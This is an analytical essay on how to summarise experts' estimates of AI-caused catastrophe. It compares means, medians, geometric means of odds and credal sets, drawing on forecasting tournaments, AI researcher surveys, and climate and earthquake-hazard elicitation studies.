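The groups disagreed most about whether the US would require testing, with medians 70 points apart. Yet the typical member of each group would not have changed their own estimate of catastrophe either way. People can therefore have very different expectations for the next few years without those expectations explaining their estimates of catastrophe.

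The question about self-copying AI was one of the best cruxes. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, and a "no" would slightly lower the concerned group's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. They did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once, which might matter more.

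Sceptics expect their estimates to change little partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A sceptic therefore has to expect small changes, and this doesn't by itself show a closed mind.

A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their estimates a lot if superforecasters changed their minds, but not at all if alignment researchers did. This is the project's best evidence that the two groups understand the risk differently, because the same news would matter to one group and not the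 other.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar but weaker pattern in *Conditional Trees*. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm caused by AI, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned it. But all the participants were either concerned experts or fairly sceptical superforecasters, so McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from forecasting skill or professional training rather than views on risk. The 2023 collaboration has much the same problem, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

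#### Where the groups agreed

Both groups expected someone to build powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. They differed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

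When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes, such as AI causing a 50% fall in population or very low human well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The organisers had changed both the deadline and the outcome, so we can't tell how much each change affected the answers. A separate question kept the 2100 deadline but asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so the gap was still wide when the question covered a less complete disaster.

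These answers suggest that the sceptics tend to expect dangerous changes to take centuries, rather than to think AI is harmless. Many of them said they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one wrote that 1% counted as a high risk. A summary that describes everyone below 1% as unconcerned would therefore be wrong.

Some of the disagreement came from general beliefs about the world rather than beliefs about AI. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. In the 2022 tournament, experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, although the difference was largest for AI.

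### How much depends on the speed of progress

A more recent panel allows a rough calculation of how much disagreement about the speed of AI progress could contribute to the gap between low and high estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

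| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Imagine experts who all accept these medians for 2100 and disagree only about which scenario will happen. If q is an expert's probability of rapid progress, and we ignore speeds in between, their overall estimate is

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

If two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it, one who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would estimate the overall risk at 3.6%, and one who thinks it has a 60% chance would estimate 6.8%. Even if one were certain of rapid progress and the other were certain it wouldn't happen, their estimates would be only 10% and 2%.

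In log-odds, the distance from 2% to 10% is about 1.7. The middle half of AI researchers' estimates in AI Impacts' latest survey ran from 1% to 25%, a distance of 3.5. Disagreement about speed could account for at most about half of that range, and about a third of the final gap between the two groups in the 2023 collaboration. Realistic disagreement would account for much less. No value of q would produce an estimate as high as 80% or as low as 0.01%.

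The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about different outcomes. The scenarios also differ only in how far AI gets by 2030, while experts may disagree about its progress over the rest of the century. The published medians don't show how much experts disagreed within each scenario. Two peaks in the answers for rapid progress alone would be much stronger evidence that experts hold two different views of the risk than two peaks in overall p(doom), because everyone would be imagining AI with the same abilities.

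In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. The remaining disagreement seems to be about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of the population. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given AI extinction about an eighth of the probability that experts did. Although these were different panels in different years, the figures suggest that superforecasters' low estimates for extinction don't come from expecting AI to be safe in general.

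### Multiplying steps and adding up routes

Experts can also reach very different figures because they break the problem up differently. In the 2023 collaboration, at least five sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity went extinct. Someone who reasons this way might list five steps, each with its probability if the earlier ones have happened:

1. Someone builds AI far more capable than people (90%).
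2. It has goals that conflict with human survival (25%).
3. Developers and governments fail to correct it (25%).
4. It gains the means to kill everyone (25%).
5. It uses them, and nobody stops it (25%).

The probability that all five happen is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.35%, even though no single step is unlikely enough to dismiss.

One of the concerned participants reversed this argument and wrote that survival required many things to go right. A person who thinks this way might list five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe: a system seizes control, people gradually hand over all important decisions, an AI-guided war escalates, someone uses AI to design a pathogen, or a small group uses AI to take permanent power. If each has a 15% chance and they are independent, humanity avoids all five with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the chance of at least one is 56%.

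Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply similar reasoning to one part of the problem, specifying the goals an AI should pursue. They argue that there is only one way to get this right and many ways to get it wrong. But the number of ways to fail doesn't determine the probability of failure. There are far more ways to misdial a phone number than to dial it correctly, but people usually get it right.

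Both methods can give wrong figures when connections between the steps or routes are overlooked. An AI capable enough to escape correction would probably also be good at gaining dangerous means, so someone who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will get too low a result. Similarly, a single failure of regulation might open all five routes. In the extreme case where the routes either all happen together or not at all, the total is 15%, not 56%. The list of steps can also leave out other ways to reach a catastrophe, and the list of routes can count the same danger twice.

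A person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either method when estimating the same outcome. So a survey could ask each expert to use both. If most experts' two answers were far apart, part of the spread in p(doom) would come from the method rather than from different expectations about AI.

Multiplication also affects whether estimates form clusters. For example, 16 experts might all accept the five-step list and give 90% to the first step, while on each of the other four steps half say 25% and half say 60%. The distribution of their overall estimates then depends on whether experts who give a high answer to one step also give high answers to the others.

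| Steps an expert puts at 60% | Resulting p(doom) | Experts, if answers to the steps are unrelated | Experts, if each person is high or low on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 1 | 8 |
| One | 0.84% | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 2.0% | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 4.9% | 4 | 0 |
| Four | 11.7% | 1 | 8 |

Experts disagree about each step by the same amount in both panels. If each expert's answer on one step is unrelated to their answers on the others, the final estimates still differ by a factor of more than 30, but they form a single hump on a log-odds scale, with most experts near the middle. If each expert gives either high answers on every step or low answers on every step, the estimates form two clusters with nobody in between.

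Real opinion is probably between these cases, since Field found that beliefs about AI cluster only loosely. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of such a panel, the two extremes become the most common results only when the correlation between each pair of steps is above one-third. Field counted statements as linked at a correlation of 0.25 or more, which is too low a cutoff to show that a panel would split. The survey also didn't cover these steps. A better test would be to ask the same experts for a probability at each step and measure how strongly their answers correlate.

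### Whether better forecasters give lower or higher figures

Forecasters' accuracy so far gives no clear reason to favour either the low or the high estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' estimates of long-term risk with their accuracy on the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Those 38 questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

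Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were also about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

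On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast was that plants would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change therefore made forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

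The AI results give some reason to discount low estimates that depend on slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about what highly capable AI would do once it existed, which was the main disagreement in the 2023 collaboration. Thirty-eight questions are also a small basis for judging forecasts that run to 2100, especially since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

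More of the tournament's questions have answers due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

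## Whether a mean that few experts hold misrepresents the field

The argument against reporting the mean of experts' estimates is short:

1. A summary of expert opinion should show where that opinion lies.
2. When experts form two clusters, their mean lies between the clusters, where there are few experts or none.
3. The mean therefore misrepresents the experts.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But people use averages not only to describe opinion, and some sets of p(doom) estimates do not have two clusters.

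### Describing opinion and choosing a probability to act on

A journalist who asks what experts think wants a description of their views, which anyone can check by counting the experts' answers. A minister deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs a probability to act on. The experts' answers are only evidence about what that probability should be, and it can be a good one even if no expert holds it.

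Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from one of two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first urn has 1 red ball and the second has 80. There is a 60% chance that she draws from the first and a 40% chance that she draws from the second. The chance of a red ball is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 80% = 32.6%, so a ticket that pays £100 for a red ball is worth £32.60. Neither urn contains 32.6% red balls, but anyone who sold the ticket for £1 or bought it for £80 would expect to lose money.

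The same is true of every bet on a single yes-or-no event. If a bet pays a when the event happens and b when it doesn't, its expected value to someone with probability p is b + (a − b)p. Averaging this over several views, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, gives

b + (a − b)(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

The separate probabilities affect the result only through their weighted mean. If 60% of the weight is on 1% and 40% is on 80%, the price of any such bet is the same as if every expert said 32.6%. Someone who accepts those weights should therefore bet at 32.6%, even though no expert gives that estimate.

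This works only for a single event. If the person draws twice from the same urn and puts the first ball back, the chance of two red balls is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.8², or about 25.6%. Squaring the single-draw chance of 32.6% gives only 10.6%. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against combining experts' probability distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, and squaring is a simple non-linear model. Readers who use p(doom) in a larger calculation need the separate estimates.

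### Headcounts as weights

If six experts say 1% and four say 80%, their mean is 32.6%. Someone who bets at that figure accepts a 60% chance that the low group is right and a 40% chance that the high group is. The urn example gives those chances as part of the set-up, but in the panel they come only from counting the experts in each group.

Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007), in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, objected that "the route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting." They added that an outlier may be correct and the experts who agree may all be wrong. They chose their 12 climate scientists to cover the range of mainstream opinion, so the number on each side depended partly on whom they invited. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to interviewing experts about health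 risks, also warns that the share of experts who give an estimate may differ from the probability that it is correct.

The combined estimate depends heavily on the weight given to each group. A reader who thinks the low group has a 90% chance of being right should bet at 8.9%, and a reader who gives it a 20% chance should bet at 64.2%. Neither reader can work out the weights just from knowing that four experts said 80%. If all four took their view from the same book, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one expert's opinion. It is much stronger evidence if they reached it through separate work.

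When experts have separate evidence, combining it can even justify a probability higher than any of theirs. Suppose two doctors start out thinking a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection. Each then sees the result of a different, independent test and raises the probability to 80%. Each result has multiplied the odds by 4, so someone who knows both results should put the odds at 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, whereas the average of the doctors' estimates is 80%.

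The betting argument shows that a sensible person can act on an estimate that nobody on the panel holds, but not that the panel's equal-weight mean is the right estimate.

People also often mistake an average for a typical opinion. Readers know that no household has 2.3 people, but an expert could believe that p(doom) is 32.6%, so readers can't tell from the average that nobody on the example panel does. Many will take "the average of ten experts' estimates is 33%", which is true of the panel, to mean "experts think there is a 33% chance", which is false. Writing "six experts said 1% and four said 80%" prevents this mistake in about as many words. The first premise is therefore sound for a writer who is describing opinion.

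### Whether few experts are near the mean

Nobody in the example panel is within 30 percentage points of the mean. The closest real case is the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Its 11 sceptics finished with a median of 0.12% and its 11 concerned participants with a median of 20%, so the average of the two medians is about 10%. Every sceptic finished at 2% or below, and at least six of the concerned participants finished at 20% or above, because 20% was their median. At most five of the 22 participants could therefore have been between 2% and 20%.

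The 10% average is also much closer, in relative terms, to the concerned group's view than to the sceptics'. It is half the concerned group's median but more than 80 times the sceptics' median, so a sceptic could fairly object that it mainly reflects the concerned group's opinion.

Averaging log-odds would not solve the problem. It gives 1.7%, which is about 14 times the sceptics' median and a twelfth of the concerned group's. No concerned participant gave an estimate that low, and only the most worried sceptics could have been close to it.

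The collaboration is only an illustration, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. They also recruited equal numbers for each side, which fixed the weights at 50/50.

The claim that few experts are near the mean is doubtful for the large surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about a quarter of the answers were from 10% up to 25%, a range that contains the mean of about 18%. The survey's published figures fit a single peak with a long upper tail.

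That mean can still mislead, because a minority of high answers pulls it well above the typical answer. At least half of the researchers who answered the general question gave 10% or less, and the mean was 1.8 times the median. Similarly, a few very rich people raise average income above what most people earn, even though many people earn amounts in between.

A skewed distribution is easier to report than a divided one. When answers are skewed, the median and mean together show that most researchers are below the average and some are far above it. For the example panel, a mean of 32.6% and a median of 1% would also suggest that some answers were high, but a reader couldn't work out that four people in ten said 80%.

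The argument fails for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, where the mean is well inside the middle half of the answers.

### How much each summary moves when a few experts change their minds

A summariser worried that the mean could mislead might use the median or the geometric mean of odds instead. Each has a different weakness, which appears when a few members of the example panel change their estimates.

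| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (six at 1%, four at 80%) | 32.6% | 1% | about 10% |
| One expert moves from 1% to 80% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 17% |
| Two experts move from 1% to 80% | 48.4% | 80% | 27% |
| One expert moves from 1% to one in a million | 32.5% | 1% | 4% |
| One expert moves from 1% to exactly 0% | 32.5% | 1% | 0% |
| All four at 80% move to 99% | 40.2% | 1% | 29% |

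Suppose six of ten experts put the risk at 1% and four put it at 80%. If two of the six switch to 80%, the median goes from 1% to 80%, although the other eight have not changed their minds. If only one switches, the panel splits evenly and the median is 40.5%, which nobody holds. In a panel with two clusters, the median mostly shows which side has the majority. It is the same for a majority of six as for a majority of nine, and it does not reflect how worried the minority is.

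The median at least means that half or more of the experts gave that figure or a lower one. This is true of the example panel, but it leaves out the most important fact about the panel.

The mean changes by about eight points for each expert who switches sides, which seems reasonable, but it hardly responds to differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski gives the example of two predictions, 1% and 10%. If the 1% is changed to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. If the expert chose 0.1% carefully, the mean discards most of that information. But if "0.1%" and "1%" are just different ways of writing "very unlikely", the geometric mean of odds turns a difference in writing habits into a threefold change in the result.

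The same thing happens near 100%. Roman Yampolskiy has given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%. If one of the four experts at 80% switched to the lower figure, the panel's geometric mean of odds would be 16%, and with the higher figure it would be 38%. The arithmetic mean would be 34.6% either way. Few people could explain what evidence would justify 99.999999% but not 99.9%, so it would be strange for a summary of the whole panel to depend on the difference.

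Exact answers of 0% and 100% cause more trouble in practice. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some researchers answered 0% to the general question and others answered 100%, so the geometric mean of the odds is undefined.

The ordinary mean can strongly play down extreme answers. When Adamczewski analysed forecasts of when AI will automate all human work, he found that the ordinary mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. He considers this adjustment very severe. It would be worse for p(doom), since about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey answered below 10%, and the adjustment would change all of their answers to 10%.

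Adamczewski chose the median for his own headline figure on automation, partly for convenience, and called his confidence that it improved on the mean "very low". He was far more confident that a summary should show the range of answers. He recommended saying that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, and that the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%. Readers who see that range are much less likely to think that most experts say about 20%.

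### Whether averaging odds is more accurate

Someone who wants a probability to act on may care more about whether it is accurate than whether it represents the experts. There is some evidence that averaging log-odds is more accurate than averaging probabilities.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues reported that their formula for combining forecasts beat several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical questions that more than 1,300 people had answered. The formula averages the forecasters' log-odds, then multiplies the result by a constant that moves the combined probability further from 50%. They reasoned that each forecaster has only some of the available information and is therefore too cautious. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, later recommended the geometric mean of odds as a default method, partly because of results like these.

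There is also a mathematical argument against the mean. When everyone learns the same new evidence, updating each estimate and then combining them should give the same result as combining them and then updating. If one expert says 1% and another says 80%, and new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe, updating before averaging gives about 45%, while averaging before updating gives about 58%.

- The geometric mean of odds is 0.20 before the evidence and 0.40 after it, in whichever order the summariser does the two calculations.
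- The mean is 40.5% before the evidence. Doubling the odds of 40.5% gives 57.7%, but doubling each expert's odds and then averaging the new probabilities gives 45.4%.

A defender of the mean can reply that the evidence should also change the experts' weights, because the expert at 80% thought that evidence more likely than the expert at 1% did. With that correction, both calculations give 57.7%. The inconsistency is therefore a good reason not to keep equal weights forever, but not a decisive objection to averaging probabilities.

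Success on geopolitical questions may not carry over to p(doom), because the formula from Satopää and colleagues assumes that forecasters' log-odds follow a bell curve around a common centre. If they do, averaging cancels much of the individual error. But if experts hold two rival pictures of AI, the centre may be a value that neither picture supports, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The choice of average becomes important when a panel has two clusters, which is also when this assumption is least believable.

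The multiplying constant is also hard to choose. Analysts estimate it from questions whose answers they know, and nobody knows what constant would suit forecasts of human extinction, or whether there should be one. A constant of 2 would cut the example panel's result from about 10% to 1.2%.

Very small probabilities must also be reliable enough to take at face value. Adamczewski makes this a condition for using the geometric mean of odds, and suggests that extreme predictions may just be overconfident. People whose forecasts are regularly scored have a reason to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, but most researchers who answer AI surveys have had no such practice.

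A direct test would need many past questions on which six in ten experts said 1% and four in ten said 80%. Forecasting tournaments often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By that measure, the mean of 32.6% would score better than the geometric mean of 10% if more than about 21% of those events had happened, and worse if fewer had. A record of forecasts on elections and wars shows how often such events happen when forecasters disagree about them, but there is no such record for existential catastrophes.

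*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) could be read as a warning against averaging p(doom) figures at all. It reports that experts' single-number forecasts in several fields had errors so extreme that their averages might never converge, and that adding more experts made the results worse. Cooke recommends combining experts' full probability distributions instead.

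The climate study by Zickfeld and colleagues shows how one answer can skew a mean. They asked their 12 scientists how much society should spend each year on research into ways of reducing emissions. The mean was about $6 billion, but without one scientist who proposed $50 billion, it was about $2 billion.

However, a p(doom) figure differs from a forecast of an amount because the outcome is either yes or no. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% also puts the chance of no catastrophe at 80%, and those two numbers are a full probability distribution. Probabilities also lie between 0% and 100%, so one member of a panel of ten can't change the mean by more than ten points. Cooke's warning would apply to a question such as how many people AI will kill by 2100, but it gives little reason to avoid averaging probabilities.

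Cooke also found that giving more weight to experts who performed better improved the results. Analysts usually measure performance with "seed questions", whose answers they already know. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some other researchers' reservations about judging experts this way. For AI catastrophe, the method might make little difference. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so giving the accurate ones more weight would probably change the average little.

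### Climate scientists' objections to averaging

Climate researchers had much the same argument decades ago. David Keith argued in 1996 that combining experts' judgements is rarely appropriate when they disagree about how the climate works. Like Zickfeld and colleagues, he held that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that it is correct. Averaging two rival theories may also give a result that matches no theory.

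Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many studies of this kind, takes a similar position. He generally advises displaying the range of expert judgements rather than combining them. He warns that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined result may not represent anyone's judgement.

Bolger and Rowe wrote that policymakers commonly need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Morgan replied in 2015 that policymakers commonly want one, but shouldn't "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements". Bolger and Rowe partly agreed, having already conceded in a footnote that combining estimates may be inappropriate when the resulting average doesn't properly represent any expert's view.

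Morgan's main example was a chart from the study by Zickfeld and colleagues, which he and Keith co-wrote. The study was about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. In 2004, in interviews lasting five to seven hours, each scientist estimated the probability that the circulation would collapse, or that its collapse would become irreversible, by 2100. They gave estimates for different amounts of global warming, and the chart has a separate line for each scientist.

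Three of the 12 experts considered a collapse impossible within a century, eight gave probabilities above zero, and one didn't answer. For 6°C of warming, six experts gave a probability of at least 10%. Four of those six gave at least 50%, and two of those four gave 90%.

Zickfeld and colleagues did not average these figures, but if all 11 scientists who answered gave one for 6°C, the counts imply a mean between 27% and 44%. At most two of the 11 gave a figure in that range, because only two were between 10% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds would have been zero, since three scientists called a collapse impossible. The median would have been the lower of the two figures between 10% and 50%. This real panel, on a question about physical science, would therefore have had a mean that few of its members held.

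The climate researchers, Zickfeld and colleagues, acknowledged that they had departed from their own rule by combining estimates elsewhere in the study where they found it useful for the discussion. The guide to interviewing experts about environmental health reports that there is no scientific consensus on when combining estimates is justified. It recommends reporting the diversity of experts' views openly, but accepts that readers sometimes need a combined figure to use or compare results.

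Keith's and Morgan's objection applies more strongly to AI if low and high estimates come from rival models. Averaging estimates is easier to defend when people share a model but disagree about its inputs. The adversarial collaboration found some sign of rival models, since news that would have changed the sceptics' estimates often mattered little to the concerned group, and vice versa. Among researchers in general, however, beliefs about AI are only loosely correlated.

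Morgan advises asking whether anyone has predictive expertise on a topic at all, especially when the outcome depends on how people and societies behave. This question applies to every summary of p(doom), because the risk from AI depends heavily on what companies and governments do. If nobody can predict that well, reporting all the estimates separately would accurately show what experts think but wouldn't make their estimates more reliable.

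### The dispute over earthquake hazard

Engineers who design dams and nuclear power stations need to know the probability that ground shaking at a site will exceed a given level in any year. Analysts disagree about which earthquake models to use, so they build a "logic tree" that splits at each disagreement into weighted branches, one for each plausible model. Each full path through the tree gives one estimate of the hazard, so the analysis produces many weighted estimates.

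Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in 2005 that engineers should use fractiles (percentiles) of these estimates instead of the mean. For example, 84% of the estimates by weight are at or below the 84th fractile. Choosing a fractile lets an engineer decide openly how cautious to be. A few estimates with low weights but very high hazards can pull the mean above most of the others, as a minority of high answers does in surveys of AI researchers.

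Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean the same year and recommended it for setting the level of shaking a building must withstand. Their case resembles the urn argument. If each weight is the probability that its model is right, then the weighted mean is the probability of strong shaking, and a fractile omits part of the information about that probability.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), describe these positions as irreconcilable and favour reporting the whole distribution. In their example, two boys have biased coins. Tim has two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Tom has three, two of which land heads 70% of the time and one 80%. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, about 54%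 of tosses will be heads.

But suppose the same boy tosses the same coin every time and we don't know which coin it is. The share of heads will settle at 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, and never at 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that earthquake hazard is like this, because the true hazard at a site doesn't switch between models from year to year. The mean will therefore almost never equal the true long-run frequency of strong shaking. They add that analysts who test only the mean against observations may reject reliable models.

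This part of their argument has little force for p(doom). A site goes through many years, some with strong shaking and some without, so strong shaking has a long-run frequency that the mean can miss. Human extinction has no such frequency because it can happen only once. For a single toss of an unknown coin, 54% is the correct betting price, even if the boy would use the same coin for every later toss.

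Marzocchi and colleagues' doubts about the weights are more relevant. Weights can be treated as probabilities of being right only if exactly one branch of the tree is correct, which they say no practitioner believes. The same problem arises with a panel of AI experts, because 1% and 80% might both be poor estimates. Perhaps the low group underestimates how quickly AI will improve and the high group underestimates how well people will respond. Anyone who thinks this is likely has no reason to split all the weight between the two groups. Marzocchi and colleagues also say that weights should allow for strongly correlated models, just as four experts who took their view from one book shouldn't count as four separate sources. If a single value is unavoidable, they consider the mean no more legitimate than the median or the mode.

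Many seismic-hazard studies publish the mean, the median and several fractiles together rather than choosing one, as Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues note in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. Engineers can use the mean if they trust the weights given to the estimates, and can see how far apart the estimates are if they don't.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 hazard studies of individual sites, using the ratio of the mean to the median as one measure of uncertainty. In published p(doom) surveys, this ratio is 1.8 for the general question in AI Impacts' latest survey, 3.2 for the same question in 2023, and 1.4 for the Summit on Existential Security. A ratio well above 1 suggests that high answers have pulled the mean away from the typical answer. But answers can form two clusters even when the ratio is 1. If five experts answer 10% and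 five answer 90%, the mean and median are both 50%, which is 40 points from every expert's answer.

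## Reporting the estimates as a set of probabilities

A summariser can report a panel's estimates as a credal set, which is a set of probabilities, instead of reducing them to one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, with each probability as one member's opinion. Philosophers often use the comparison to describe one person's uncertainty, but it applies literally to a panel of experts. The summariser still has to decide which probabilities to include, and whether to add any that nobody on the panel gave.

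### Four ways to build the set

The table applies four methods to the example panel of six experts at 1% and four at 80%.

| Method | Set for the example panel | Includes the mean of 32.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare points | 1% and 80% only | no |
| Convex hull | everything from 1% to 80% | yes |
| Middle half | everything from 1% to 80% | yes |
| Two intervals | 0.5% to 1.5%, and 75% to 85% | no |

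**Bare points** list only the figures that people gave. The list is easy to read when ten people give two distinct answers. For the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023, it would be a long list of mostly round numbers, and an answer from one person would look as important as an answer from hundreds.

**The convex hull** is the range from the lowest estimate to the highest, so two people determine it. In the 2023 survey those estimates were 0% and 100%, so the hull rules nothing out. New evidence can't narrow it. Updating a credal set means applying Bayes' rule to each probability in it. This leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, and the updated probabilities in between still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

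Updating works better when nobody is certain. If the experts agree that some new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe, the ends of the example panel's hull move from 1% and 80% to 2.0% and 88.9%. The summariser gets the same set whether they build it before or after the update, but an equal-weight mean depends on the order.

**The middle half** leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, so one extreme estimate can't widen it. With ten experts, it runs from the third-lowest figure to the eighth-lowest, which are 1% and 80% here. If only two experts had said 80%, the eighth-lowest figure would be 1%, and the summary would leave out the high group. The method suits AI Impacts' latest survey, which shows no sign of a gap, as long as readers know that about a quarter of researchers gave figures above the range.

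**Two intervals** preserve the gap between the clusters and allow for rounding. The widths in the table assume that someone who writes 1% would accept 0.5% to 1.5%, and someone who writes 80% would accept 75% to 85%. It would be better to ask the experts what ranges they would accept. A summariser should also test for two clusters first, because two intervals for the AI researchers would show a gap where about a quarter of their answers lie.

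Like the mean, the hull hides the gap in the example panel, because it includes values such as 32.6% that no expert gave. Ten experts spaced evenly from 1% to 80% would have the same hull. So would a panel with one expert at 1%, one at 80% and eight at 32.6%, most of whom would endorse the mean. Unlike the mean, the hull does show that at least one expert gave 1% and at least one gave 80%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes an example by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Suppose you have to predict who will win two tennis matches. In the first, you have never heard of either player. In the second, you know that one player is far better but not which one. A wide interval around 50% could represent your opinion of both matches. But in the second match you have good reason to think that a probability near 50% is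 wrong, and the interval doesn't show this.

### Whether the set should include compromises

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a credal set should always be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. He reasoned that someone torn between two probabilities has suspended judgement and shouldn't rule out any way of settling the conflict. The averages, he wrote in 1980, "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that he never clearly explained why weighted averages in particular should count as potential resolutions.

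This hardly matters for a single event, but it causes difficulty with two or more. For one event, the hull from 1% to 80% contains the mean (32.6%), the geometric mean of odds (about 10%), and any other compromise between the two groups.

Suppose two companies each plan to release a powerful AI system. All ten experts think a disaster at one company would not change the probability of a disaster at the other. The low group puts the probability of each disaster at 1%, and the high group puts it at 80%. The last row of the table averages the two views, with a weight of 0.6 for the low group and 0.4 for the high group.

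| View | Each disaster | Both disasters | Second disaster, if the first happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| High group | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Weighted average | 32.6% | 25.6% | 78.5% |

As with two draws from one unknown urn, squaring 32.6% gives only 10.6%, the figure that independence would require. The averaged view instead implies that the first disaster would more than double the probability of the second, which every expert on the panel denies. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the low group has weight w, the probability of both disasters exceeds the independent value by

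w(1 − w)(0.80 − 0.01)²

This is zero only when one group has all the weight, so every compromise that Levi would add to the set contradicts something the experts agree on. The hull also leaves out a compromise that is consistent with what they agree on, namely 32.6% for each disaster and 10.6% for both.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, made this one of their main objections to convex sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, give a medical example where it leads to a bad decision. Two doctors must choose between two treatments, one that works if the patient has an allergy and one that works if the patient doesn't. One doctor puts the chance of the allergy at 40% and the chance of sunshine at 20%. The other says 60% and 80%. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

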